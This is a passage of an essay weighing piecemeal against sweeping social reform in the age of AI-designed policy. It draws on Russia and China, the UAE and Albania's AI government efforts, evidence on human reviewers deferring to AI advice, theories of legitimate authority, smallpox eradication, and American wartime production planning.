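Popper argued that social experiments don't have to involve a whole society. He counted a new tax, a new kind of life insurance, and the opening of a shop as experiments. How much a government gains by experimenting first depends on what it can learn and what it loses by waiting.

Suppose a reform has a 70 per cent chance of benefiting the country by 100 units and a 30 per cent chance of harming it by 150. If the government adopts it everywhere at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. The government could instead try the reform in a tenth of the country and decide about the rest later, though the delay would make any later effects, good or bad, a tenth smaller.

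If the reform works, the trial area gains 10 and the rest of the country later gains 0.9 × 90 = 81, for a total of 91. If it fails and the government stops there, the country loses only 15.

| What the government does | If the reform works | If the reform fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts it everywhere now | 100 | −150 | 25 |
| Holds a trial that reveals the truth | 91 | −15 | about 59 |
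| Holds a trial that reveals nothing, then adopts it | 91 | −136.5 | about 23 |

A perfect trial more than doubles the value of the reform, while a useless one lowers it by only about 2. In this example, the government should hold the trial if the trial has more than about a 6 per cent chance of revealing the truth.

Delay can do much more harm than that. If waiting halved the later effects instead of cutting them by a tenth, a perfect trial would be worth 34 and a useless one about 14. The trial would then be worth holding only if it had at least about a 56 per cent chance of revealing the truth. Waiting harms people in an epidemic, or when a better way of sending out ambulances could save 1,000 lives a year. If the ambulance scheme worked, a two-year trial in a tenth of the country would mean 1,800 avoidable deaths elsewhere.

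Being able to undo a reform can be almost as valuable as testing it. Suppose the government adopts the reform everywhere, but can spot a failure and cancel the reform after losing 50 instead of 150. The expected value is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, close to the 59 from a perfect trial. If the government could stop the loss at 30, acting at once would be better than the trial. So besides a plan's expected benefit, the government needs to know how soon a failure would show and how much of it people could reverse.

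An AI system could include all this in its calculation and recommend a trial itself. Simulated trials could come first, though they have the weaknesses described earlier. But the calculation must include the probability that the trial will show whether the plan works, and for a sweeping plan that probability may be low.

### Reforms that work only together

The best objection to Popper is that some reforms work only when made together. Suppose one state company owns every food shop in a country and the government fixes food prices. If the government frees prices but keeps the company, the company overcharges everybody. If it breaks up the company but keeps the fixed prices, the new shops can't cover their costs. Either reform alone leaves the country worse off, but both together make it better off. A government that tried one reform at a time would see that the first did harm, reverse it,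 and never discover the gain from doing both.

Alexander compares step-by-step reform to climbing hills. Someone who only walks uphill will get stuck on top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher peak is visible across the valley. Alexander therefore proposes "multifaceted social engineering", which tackles a set of connected problems together without rebuilding everything. Examples include Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal during the Depression and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. Neither leader planned every detail, and both had enthusiastic public support.

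The valley is also a problem for Alexander's proposal, because conditions may get worse before they get better. Two years into a bad plan, the figures may look just like those of a good plan that hasn't yet paid off, so supporters of the bad plan can always ask for more time.

A government could try the whole food package in one province, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because provinces trade with one another. If food prices were free in one province and fixed at a low level next door, traders would bring in food from the neighbours to sell at the higher price. The trial province would have full shops partly because its neighbours' shops were emptier, so the reform would work less well nationally than it had in the trial. A trial can also make a policy look worse than it is. A province that taxed pollution on its own might drive its factories across the border, although a national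 tax would have cleaned them up.

Some changes cannot be made partially. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, all its drivers had to switch at the same time. But the Swedes knew what they were changing to, because most of Europe already drove on the right. A country that adopted an entirely new economic system would have no other country's experience to learn from.

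### Russia in 1992 and China after 1978

The best-known comparison of fast and gradual reform is between Russia and China. On 2 January 1992, days after the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian government freed most prices. It also opened trade, cut spending and later that year began giving people vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold during 1992. Output fell by roughly 40 per cent over the 1990s, according to official figures, which missed much unofficial business. Male life expectancy fell from about 63 in 1991 to below 58 in 1994.

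China's leaders began reforming in the late 1970s without a blueprint. In 1978 villagers in Anhui province secretly divided their collective land among households. Harvests improved, provincial officials protected the practice, and by 1984 it covered nearly all of rural China. In 1980 the government opened four special economic zones to foreign investors, and later extended similar rules to other coastal cities. Factories still had to deliver their planned quotas at fixed prices, but could sell anything extra at market prices. The economy grew by an average of more than 9 per cent a year for three decades.

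Some Chinese scholars explicitly connected this approach with Popper. According to *Popper's Return Engagement* in The National Interest, three of them told the country's leaders at a 1987 conference in Wuhan that they had given up utopian engineering for piecemeal engineering. The scholars did not mention Popper's writing about closed societies.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz blamed much of Russia's collapse on the speed and order of its reforms, which privatised companies before the country had the laws and institutions to supervise their owners. Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Russian government, and Wing Thye Woo argued that starting conditions mattered more. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in farming when the reforms began, compared with about 14 per cent in Russia. China could grow by letting poor farmers move into new factories while the old state factories kept running, whereas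 Russia had to move people out of factories making goods nobody would buy, and those workers had more to lose.

Other countries give each side some support. Vietnam freed its prices quickly in 1989 and grew fast, which suggests a poor farming country can do well with rapid reform. Poland was much more industrial, but it also reformed rapidly, in 1990, and its output began to recover within about two years. So speed alone doesn't seem to explain what happened in Russia. Poland and Vietnam had governments that could collect taxes and enforce their decisions, while Russia's state was falling apart.

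Gradual reform had already gone badly in the Soviet Union. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's government let some enterprises offer higher prices for materials while holding state factories to fixed prices. The economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed how this could divert timber or steel from factories that needed it more. China limited the problem by enforcing deliveries under the old quotas. By the end of 1991, Russian shops were nearly empty and the government had almost run out of foreign currency, so waiting for the results of a trial would have been harmful.

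More than thirty years later, economists still disagree about how much of the damage in Russia came from freeing prices, from privatisation and from the collapse of the state. All three happened at nearly the same time, which is the situation Popper warned about. China's leaders could see one province's harvests before deciding about the next, so they had better evidence even when their policies were wrong. But the comparison can't show that Russia would have done better on China's path, because Russia did not have China's farmers or a working state to enforce the quotas.

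### Whether fast AI progress leaves time for small steps

Piecemeal reform takes time, and rapid progress in AI could leave little of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect problems to arrive in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction and dictatorships strengthened by AI. If the economy changed completely every two years, the results of a three-year trial of a reform would be out of date by the time it ended.

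In *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that piecemeal reform is insufficient during the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything. Solving the most urgent problem first doesn't help much when many huge problems arrive together. For example, governments would have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. MacAskill worries that the piecemeal approach would favour quick gains over humanity's long-term prospects.

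Popper's rule for setting priorities was to fight the greatest and most concrete suffering first. Applied to AI, this rule probably favours curing diseases, because sick people can describe their suffering now, while the dangers of moving too fast are mostly forecasts.

MacAskill rejects utopian blueprints as firmly as Popper did, because earlier generations' ideal societies now look appalling. He suggests aiming instead for "viatopia", a state from which society could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to a teenager getting a good education before knowing what career to choose. His provisional list of viatopia's features includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars, debate in which better arguments win over time, and keeping a wide variety of futures possible.

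This leaves the final goal open, so it avoids one of Popper's main objections, that people's ideals change before they reach a distant goal. But items on the list can conflict. For example, banning a dangerous technology lowers the risk of catastrophe but also closes off some futures. MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which would make any mistake in their design hard to correct. And a government could present almost any sweeping plan as a necessary step towards abundance and security, so the goal doesn't by itself limit how much it changes at once.

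In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. But he argued that governments "can't take big ambitious steps yet", because nobody knows enough about the technology or its economics. Early rules tend to shape everything that follows. A government worried about AI systems escaping control might set up an agency for that danger, then discover that the real problem was a few companies with too much power and that the agency was now protecting them.

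Ball's reasoning about rules for AI applies at least as strongly to redesigning a whole society. He prefers measures that would help in almost any future, such as requiring AI companies to be open about their safety work and protecting employees who report dangers. He also accepts early action against well-understood threats, such as the one quantum computers pose to current encryption. He has revised his own position as AI has changed, opposing a Californian AI safety bill in 2024 but supporting its successor in 2025 after new models impressed him.

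Ball shares some of MacAskill's concerns. He finds it very troubling that nobody has described an attractive and stable society after superintelligence, and he also wants to avoid locking in a bad one. But he thinks that if governments take only modest steps for now, they mostly preserve their choices. MacAskill thinks that without a positive vision, markets and rivalry between countries will determine the outcome. Ball's worry that AI companies might become worth $50 trillion each gives MacAskill's view some support, because companies that large could be very hard to regulate later.

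In the earlier example, suppose each year of waiting carries a 5 per cent chance that somebody gains enough power to block any later reform. Waiting two years would then lose about a tenth of the expected benefits, and even a trial with a small chance of showing whether the reform works would be worth holding. If the chance were 30 per cent a year, waiting two years would lose about half, and a government might do better to act at once on a reform it could not test. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and people who want to adopt a sweeping plan immediately have a reason to say it is high.

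## How governments adopt AI plans and what gives a plan authority

No government has yet adopted an AI system's design for a whole society. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have given AI a formal role in government, but both have announced much more than they have achieved.

### What the Emirates have announced and done

In April 2025 the Emirati Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to link every federal and local law to court rulings, official procedures and public services. An AI system would then track the laws' effects daily and regularly suggest changes. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* forecasts that this will make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. A month later officials said they planned to simulate a law's effects before issuing it, and that human legislators would still approve every law, according to UAE Legislation's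 *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* reports that a government white paper in January 2026 gave clarity and coherence in law priority over speed.

In April 2026 the government set a much bigger target. It wants AI agents to run half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, with what the prime minister called "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). By August the project had extended to policymaking, with more than 100 federal officials attending a workshop on using AI to help formulate policy, under the motto "human leads, AI enables" (Webindia123, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*, 2026). In September the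 Cabinet approved an AI adviser made up of 32 assistants that will analyse policies and laws, make recommendations and follow up on ministers' decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026).

The results are more modest. In May 2026 the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes them mainly as aids to existing staff. The prime minister said the same month that AI already helped to design policies, but the official account, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026), gives no example. According to TAG 91.1's *Sheikh Mansour reviews second phase of Agentic AI project*, the first phase built up the government's capabilities,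 surveyed its services and set priorities. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that in November, nineteen months after the Cabinet approved the new office, its secretary-general still described the legislative system as something the government was working on. None of these statements gives evidence that AI has improved an Emirati law or policy.

*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the strategy the Cabinet approved in November promises to halve the time it takes to develop a strategy and to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90 per cent. The time saved is easy to measure, but the improvement in quality depends on what the government decides to count as quality.

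The government also judges ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new system. A minister who spends three months finding a flaw in a recommended policy may look worse than one who signs it the same day. A later decree-law may counteract this. *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (The National, 8 December 2026) reported that the law requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations. The law also bars AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities, which seems to conflict with April's promise of autonomous decisions.

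### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI avatar called Diella to his cabinet in September 2025 and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. In February 2026 it won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was technically still a chatbot that month, and that no public evidence showed it could make decisions on its own.

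Prosecutors, meanwhile, were investigating the state agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director face charges, but as of August nobody had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

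The case suggests how an AI system that isn't corrupt could still fail, though it isn't evidence that Diella is corrupt or has failed. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. An AI system can't weigh an appeal that someone has withdrawn out of fear. Similarly, if an official writes a tender that requires ten years' experience with a product only one firm sells, an impartial system will correctly pick that firm. It could learn to flag such tenders, but somebody outside the agency would have to receive the warning and act on it.

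Neither country is redesigning a whole society. The Emirati programme changes how the government works, and Diella has changed very little so far. A long series of AI-drafted amendments could eventually transform a legal system without anyone approving a sweeping plan, but that would be a different process, with chances to stop along the way.

### Deferring to the advice

The UAE's safeguard is that a human reviews the AI system's proposals. How well this works depends on what reviewers do when the advice is wrong.

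Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given unaltered recommendations. If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, they lowered them by about 23 percentage points.

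Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar pattern outside medicine in experiments they published in January 2026. People solved reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that the researchers had sometimes set up to give wrong answers. Compared with people working alone, those with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

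Evidence about officials is less alarming, though it is older. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The timing may have affected the result. The civil servants were probably warier of algorithms than usual because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The experiment also doesn't show whether officials trust both kinds of adviser too much.

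Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths 28.4 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups, so something else may explain part of the drop.

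Still, deferring is often sensible. Suppose 10 per cent of an AI system's proposals are bad, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones but also rejects a tenth of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she stops 50 bad ones and rejects 90 good ones, so her work is worthwhile only if a bad proposal does at least 1.8 times as much harm as a good one does good. If the system improves until only 1 per cent of its proposals are bad, she stops 5 bad ones and rejects 99 good ones, and that ratio has to be about 20.

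As AI gets better, a government will have good reasons to stop reviewing routine decisions such as hospital appointments. A sweeping plan still warrants review because adopting a bad one could easily do more than 20 times as much harm as failing to adopt a good one. But officials who have learned from hundreds of routine approvals that checking is a waste of time may not check the plan either.

Reviewers may also have less time for each draft. Twenty reviewers with about 32,000 working hours a year between them can spend 320 hours on each of 100 draft laws, but only 32 hours on each if AI lets ministries produce 1,000. A second AI system could do some of the checking, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the drafts.

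### From approval to practice

Interested parties can influence a plan by shaping the inputs before the calculation or by amending the text afterwards. A landlords' association, for example, may drop its opposition to a housing plan in return for one exemption. Suppose a plan has 20 parts that depend on one another, and each has a 95 per cent chance of getting through the cabinet and parliament unchanged. If those chances are independent, the whole plan has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through intact. Some changes will improve the plan, since landlords may know things the planner missed. An AI system could also recalculate the plan after each amendment, if politicians were willing to reopen what they had just agreed.

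Agencies then have to carry the plan out. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied an American programme of the late 1960s that was meant to create about 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California. It had money and hardly any opponents, yet after several years it had created few jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the participants had to reach. If each has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 70 succeed is less than 3 per cent.

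That calculation is too pessimistic because, as Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982, people who fail to agree can try again. With a second attempt at each agreement, the chance of getting all 70 rises to about 84 per cent. AI agents could make second attempts easier by redrafting contracts and chasing replies. They would help less where an agency lacked nurses or building land.

Citizens can also refuse to comply. Tanzania's government used force against people who resisted its villages, but even an elected government acting within the law can be forced to abandon a plan. In 1989 and 1990 Britain replaced its local taxes on homes with a largely flat charge per adult, which opponents called the poll tax. In economic theory such a charge is efficient, because nobody can reduce it by working less. Parliament had approved it, but many people thought it outrageous that a rich man might owe no more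 than his gardener, and millions did not pay. A protest in London in March 1990 turned into a riot, and a year later the government announced that it would scrap the charge.

Refusal can spread because each person who refuses makes it safer for others to do the same. Suppose people owe £100, those taken to court have to pay £400 in all, and the courts can handle 50,000 cases a year. If 100,000 people refuse, each has a 50 per cent chance of ending up in court, so refusing costs £200 on average, more than paying. If a million refuse, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the average cost to £20. Refusing is cheaper on average than paying once more than 200,000 people refuse.

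AI could remove this limit. A system that handles a million cases as easily as fifty thousand would keep the cost of refusing at £400. The Emirati legislative project already includes a plan to connect laws to government databases so that the state can enforce them immediately, according to UAE Legislation. With enough automation, a government could make a plan work even if most people hated it. Their refusal would no longer be a practical problem, and the remaining objection would be that the government had no right to impose the plan.

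### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund argues that being right about what to do doesn't give anyone the right to make others do it. He calls the opposite view the expert/boss fallacy. A passenger who knows the fastest way to the airport may tell the taxi driver, but he may not grab the wheel. For Estlund, political power needs a justification acceptable from any reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the relevant experts are. An AI system that has solved famous problems in mathematics has shown everyone its mathematical ability, but not that it is the right judge of whether a town should keep its park.

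Robert Dahl had a more practical objection to rule by the wise, which he called guardianship: nobody had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it would require. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that a superintelligent system might meet the knowledge requirement, so this part of the objection may not last. Dahl also argued that governing involves moral judgements about which risks and sacrifices are acceptable, and that knowing the facts doesn't settle these, an argument that applies to AI systems however much they know.

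Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere in their lives at will, even if no one ever does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On his view, if ministers could use an AI system's plan to move any family at any time, and the family had no effective way to contest the decision, the ministers would dominate that family even if they meant well and never moved it.

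On Joseph Raz's account, a plan could have authority without anyone's consent. His "service conception" holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, parents already have reason to give their children a safe dose of medicine, so they should follow the dose on the bottle, which few could work out themselves. Supporters of a sound plan could similarly argue that people already have reason to want clean air and good schools, and that the AI system can work out how to get them better than they can.

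I think this is the strongest argument for obeying such a plan, but it supports less than a sweeping plan needs.

 

Raz thought that authority varies with the subject and the person. For example, he said a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety. A plan that covers housing, courts, schools and farming would need a separate case for its authority in each. Raz also accepted that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well. Choosing whom to marry is one such decision, and a plan for new ways of living would involve many others. People also need some way to judge an authority's record, and a new social order has no years of use to judge by, as the dose on a medicine bottle does.

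### Rost's six conditions

Rost turns these arguments into a test for any AI system with a role in governing, and applies it to an imagined superintelligence that has binding authority over one limited field, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. In this scenario, elected bodies keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and must renew it regularly. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

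| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system does only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better design might fix |
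| Resilience | Government can cope if the system fails | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | The system must answer for its actions and face sanctions | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Subsidiarity fails because a limited mandate tends to grow. Legislatures may give an AI system more fields to manage because it did well in the first, a crisis may push the system beyond its powers, and the boundaries between fields are vague. Elected representatives might approve every step. Rost thinks independent review of clearly drawn limits could slow this growth, and that having several AI systems check one another could reduce the danger of relying on one.

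A formal right to object may not be enough. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft European Union law on collective action by workers, enough to force the European Commission to reconsider it. The Commission withdrew the draft, but said this was because it lacked support among member governments, not because the Commission accepted the parliaments' objections.

Rost observes that safeguards which normally fail separately could fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor, check whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else next time. Each of these checks requires overseers who can judge the bank's work. If nobody can judge an AI system's work, explanations, hearings and threats of dismissal all stop working.

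Rost considers the objection that the result is circular, since a system defined as beyond human understanding was bound to fail a test built from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy accountability, while emergency powers strain corrigibility. This shows that not everything fails the test, but it only partly answers the objection, because the imagined system fails on legitimacy largely by definition.

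That failure also depends on the debatable claim that an AI system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people could follow. Finding a good plan is often much harder than understanding why it is good. A system might search through a billion timetables by methods nobody can follow, then explain its choice on one page. Rost accepts that the difficulty becomes a technical problem if it is only a lack of tools for interpreting AI systems. A one-page explanation would help less with a plan whose effects depended on thousands of connected changes.

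The imagined system gives orders, whereas the Emirati and Albanian systems so far mostly assist. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in 2016, when it let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending with a secret formula, as long as they were warned about its limits and it didn't determine the sentence. This arrangement works if a judge can form her own view of the defendant. A cabinet that couldn't form its own view of a plan would keep the legal power to reject it but have little basis for doing so.

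### When consent matters

A plan is most likely to fail for lack of consent when it depends on effort that nobody can enforce. A government can order teachers into a new kind of school, and an AI system can record that they turned up, but neither can make them care whether a struggling child learns to read. A plan to install new railway signals needs far less goodwill from passengers. Sweeping plans usually need a lot of goodwill because they change many people's work at once.

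Early opposition doesn't always last. Stockholm tried out a charge for driving into the city in the first half of 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it in a referendum that September. By then they had seen it reduce traffic, and they knew they could vote to end it.

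Whether a plan that works can still be wrong is harder to settle. Suppose a government secretly follows an AI system's plan to rewrite inheritance and education law, and ten years later nearly everyone is 5 per cent richer. People who judge institutions only by their results would call the plan justified, and Rost considers this the strongest case for AI government. They can add that nobody agreed to the old laws either, because people are born under them and every election leaves millions with a government they voted against.

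Legitimacy plausibly requires that people can find out what the government intends and object to it, and that they have a real chance of changing or ending it. This is weaker than requiring everyone's consent, which no government has. The secret plan fails the weaker requirement even if everybody gains. Many people would accept much less consultation for a few months during an epidemic, but that is much harder to defend for a plan that decides how people will live for decades, especially if they can't reverse it. People's later gratitude doesn't show that the plan was legitimate, because the plan may have helped to shape that gratitude, as in Tanzania.

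Human review alone doesn't meet this requirement. About nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreign nationals, who cannot vote there. The decree-law may stop AI systems from governing them, but it gives them no more say over their laws. A law that an AI system drafted and the Cabinet issued has the same claim to their obedience as one that officials drafted.

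## When large plans have worked and how AI could be used in them

Scott chose to explain disasters, so his cases cannot show whether large plans ever succeed. Two enormous efforts that succeeded were the eradication of smallpox and American weapons production in the Second World War, though neither was meant to redesign a society.

### Smallpox eradication

The World Health Organization committed to eradicating smallpox in 1959, but made slow progress until it began a more intensive programme in 1967. Henderson's *Eradication* reports that the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977 and that the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. The Center for Global Development puts the cost at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, with the affected countries paying about two-thirds.

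In 1964 a WHO committee called for vaccinating everyone. According to Lane's *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (2006), it assumed that smallpox was highly contagious and would reach any unprotected group. Experience in Nigeria soon cast doubt on this. Early in 1967 an American doctor, William Foege, faced an outbreak in the east of the country before his first vaccine shipments arrived. He asked missionaries and friends with small supplies to vaccinate only people who had been close to a patient, and the outbreak soon ended. His team then ran a thorough mass campaign in the city of Abakaliki that effectively vaccinated 88 per cent of the population, but the city still had an outbreak of 33 cases.

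A simple model would not have predicted that outbreak. If each patient would infect three people in a city where no one was protected, and the unprotected 12 per cent were spread evenly across the city, each patient would infect 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 others on average. An outbreak would then average fewer than two cases, including the first. The coverage figure was right, but the model wrongly assumes that unprotected people mix evenly with everyone else. Most of the Abakaliki patients belonged to a church that refused vaccination, so they mixed mainly with other unprotected people.

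Smallpox also turned out to spread slowly. Patients rarely infected more than three others, and most were too ill to travel while infectious. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. In autumn 1968 the American-run programme in West Africa therefore shifted its main effort from mass vaccination to finding and containing outbreaks.

Official reports in Nigeria covered only about 5 per cent of smallpox cases, so teams took pictures of the rash to markets and schools and asked who had seen it. They isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts, then the contacts' contacts. Many families had been hiding patients because they believed that anyone sent to a smallpox hospital would die, so the teams let relatives nurse patients at home.

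Eastern Nigeria stopped smallpox transmission in five months after vaccinating only 750,000 of its 12 million people. According to *Western and Central Africa*, a chapter in the WHO's history of the campaign, reported cases in Nigeria as a whole fell from 4,753 in 1967 to 203 in 1969, even though teams were searching harder for them. Western and central Africa's last case was in May 1970.

The programme only partly changed its strategy. Henderson, who led it globally, later said it was a myth that the WHO had conceived the programme as mass vaccination, because staff already had instructions in a 1966 manual to find and contain cases. Mass vaccination also continued in many places, so these figures don't isolate the effect of containment. Three districts in West Java used different combinations of the two methods, which allowed a rough comparison. Indonesian officials concluded from the results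 that containment worked better.

An AI system that accepted the 1964 committee's view of the disease could have produced a technically sound plan for vaccinating everyone, with excellent routes. But an AI system might also have corrected the committee. In 1948 a doctor named C.W. Dixon had described stopping an outbreak in Libya by vaccinating the people around each patient. A system that had read this report could have suggested testing the method years before Foege ran short of vaccine.

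Wrong assumptions misled researchers even after smallpox had been eradicated. In 2002 Edward Kaplan and colleagues modelled a terrorist attack with smallpox and concluded that mass vaccination would work better than containment. Lane objects that they assumed patients would infect others before showing symptoms and health workers would find only half of the contacts. Containment did better in other models, whose assumptions were closer to experience in the field.

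The WHO's earlier campaign against malaria, which ran from about 1955 to 1970 and took more than a third of the organisation's spending, failed despite having a clear goal. Henderson describes a manual that required identical job descriptions in every country and even specified which charts to hang on office walls. The campaign's leaders effectively stopped research because they thought they already had the technology they needed. The smallpox programme set broad goals, let countries decide how to meet them, and encouraged research despite opposition from senior WHO officials. Smallpox was also a much easier target, because it had no animal host and a single dose of a heat-stable vaccine gave protection. Even so, Henderson thought the smallpox programme had only just succeeded.

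### American war production

Early in World War II, American agencies gave so many military contracts the top priority rating that the rating meant little. Officials added higher ratings, but the problem continued. The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942, then tried to approve each manufacturer's materials centrally. Time magazine reported that red tape had made this scheme unworkable.

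Its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, covered only steel, copper and aluminium. The Board announced it on 2 November 1942, put it partly into effect on 1 April 1943, and made it compulsory on 1 July. By then fourteen agencies, including the War and Navy Departments, were receiving quarterly allotments, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

Subcontractors listed the metal they needed for each product and sent the lists to the main contractors, who added their own needs and passed the totals to the agencies. The Board compared the agencies' requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a share. The agencies divided their shares among contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest to their subcontractors. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel when the expected supply was 15.4 million. The Board allotted them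 16.7 million.

Munitions output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943 at constant prices. American factories built more than 96,000 aircraft in 1944. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) credits the plan with controlling what factories built and when, though it took many thousands of people to run. Some historians went further and called it the masterstroke that won the war.

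Monthly figures make that hard to believe. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, calculate that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Growth sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943, but it did not generally speed up when the plan began. In the second half of 1943 the agencies didn't hand out all the available copper, which suggests that copper was no longer very scarce.

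Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. The government offered good prices and helped pay for new factories, so firms and workers rushed in, and output rose once the factories were ready. The aluminium company Alcoa, for example, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 after government contracts let it expand at little risk.

The government chose the products, bought most of them and controlled many prices, so this was not an ordinary market. But the government largely left firms to work out how to make the products. America also had advantages that a planner elsewhere could not copy: plentiful raw materials, oceans that kept enemy bombers away, and about five million unemployed people at the end of 1941.

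An AI system could have calculated the allotments in hours and done much of the paperwork, so the plan might have started while metal was still scarce. But the system would still have depended on the agencies' reports, and an office in Dayton, Ohio, that allocated aluminium to aircraft makers apparently overstated its needs to get a bigger share.

### What the successes had in common

Both efforts had a narrow goal that most of the people involved accepted, and staff could see results quickly. New cases of smallpox usually appeared within about two weeks of exposure, and the Board calculated munitions output every month. By contrast, the WHO's campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, treated 50 million people in 46 countries but did not track cases for its first ten years. When staff finally tested blood samples, they found so many hidden infections that eradication was impossible.

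The people doing the work could change their methods, as the smallpox teams did when they let families nurse patients at home. Both efforts also had a natural end. Countries could stop vaccinating once smallpox was eradicated, and the War Production Board closed in November 1945. But wartime measures don't always end with the war. Britain, for example, kept some food rationing until 1954.

Two successes cannot prove that these features cause success. The malaria campaign failed despite having a clear goal and an intended end. But quick results and freedom to adapt probably helped people notice and correct mistakes.

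A redesign of a whole society could have some of the same features. In the five or so years after 1868, Japan's new leaders abolished the feudal domains, introduced compulsory schooling and conscription, and replaced taxes in rice with a money tax on land. They shared the fairly narrow aim of making Japan strong enough to resist the Western powers, and they could copy institutions that already worked abroad. They also revised their plans, loosening central control of schools in 1879 and tightening it again in 1880.

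Japan industrialised quickly and stayed independent, so it is a serious counterexample to the claim that sweeping change must fail. But the changes also led to violence, as peasants rioted against conscription and the new taxes, and former samurai rebelled in 1877.

An AI plan for an entirely new way of living would have no foreign model to copy, and people would probably agree less about its aim. Its results would also take longer to appear. A government can count school attendance every week, but it may take twenty years to learn whether a new kind of schooling prepared children well for adult life. Local freedom would be easier to provide, because the plan could fix a few things that affect everyone, as the Board did with three metals, and leave other choices to towns and firms, though leaving more to them would make the plan less sweeping. Because a society is never finished, a government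 could set a date for reviewing the plan but could not expect to dissolve it like a wartime agency.

### Chile's Project Cybersyn

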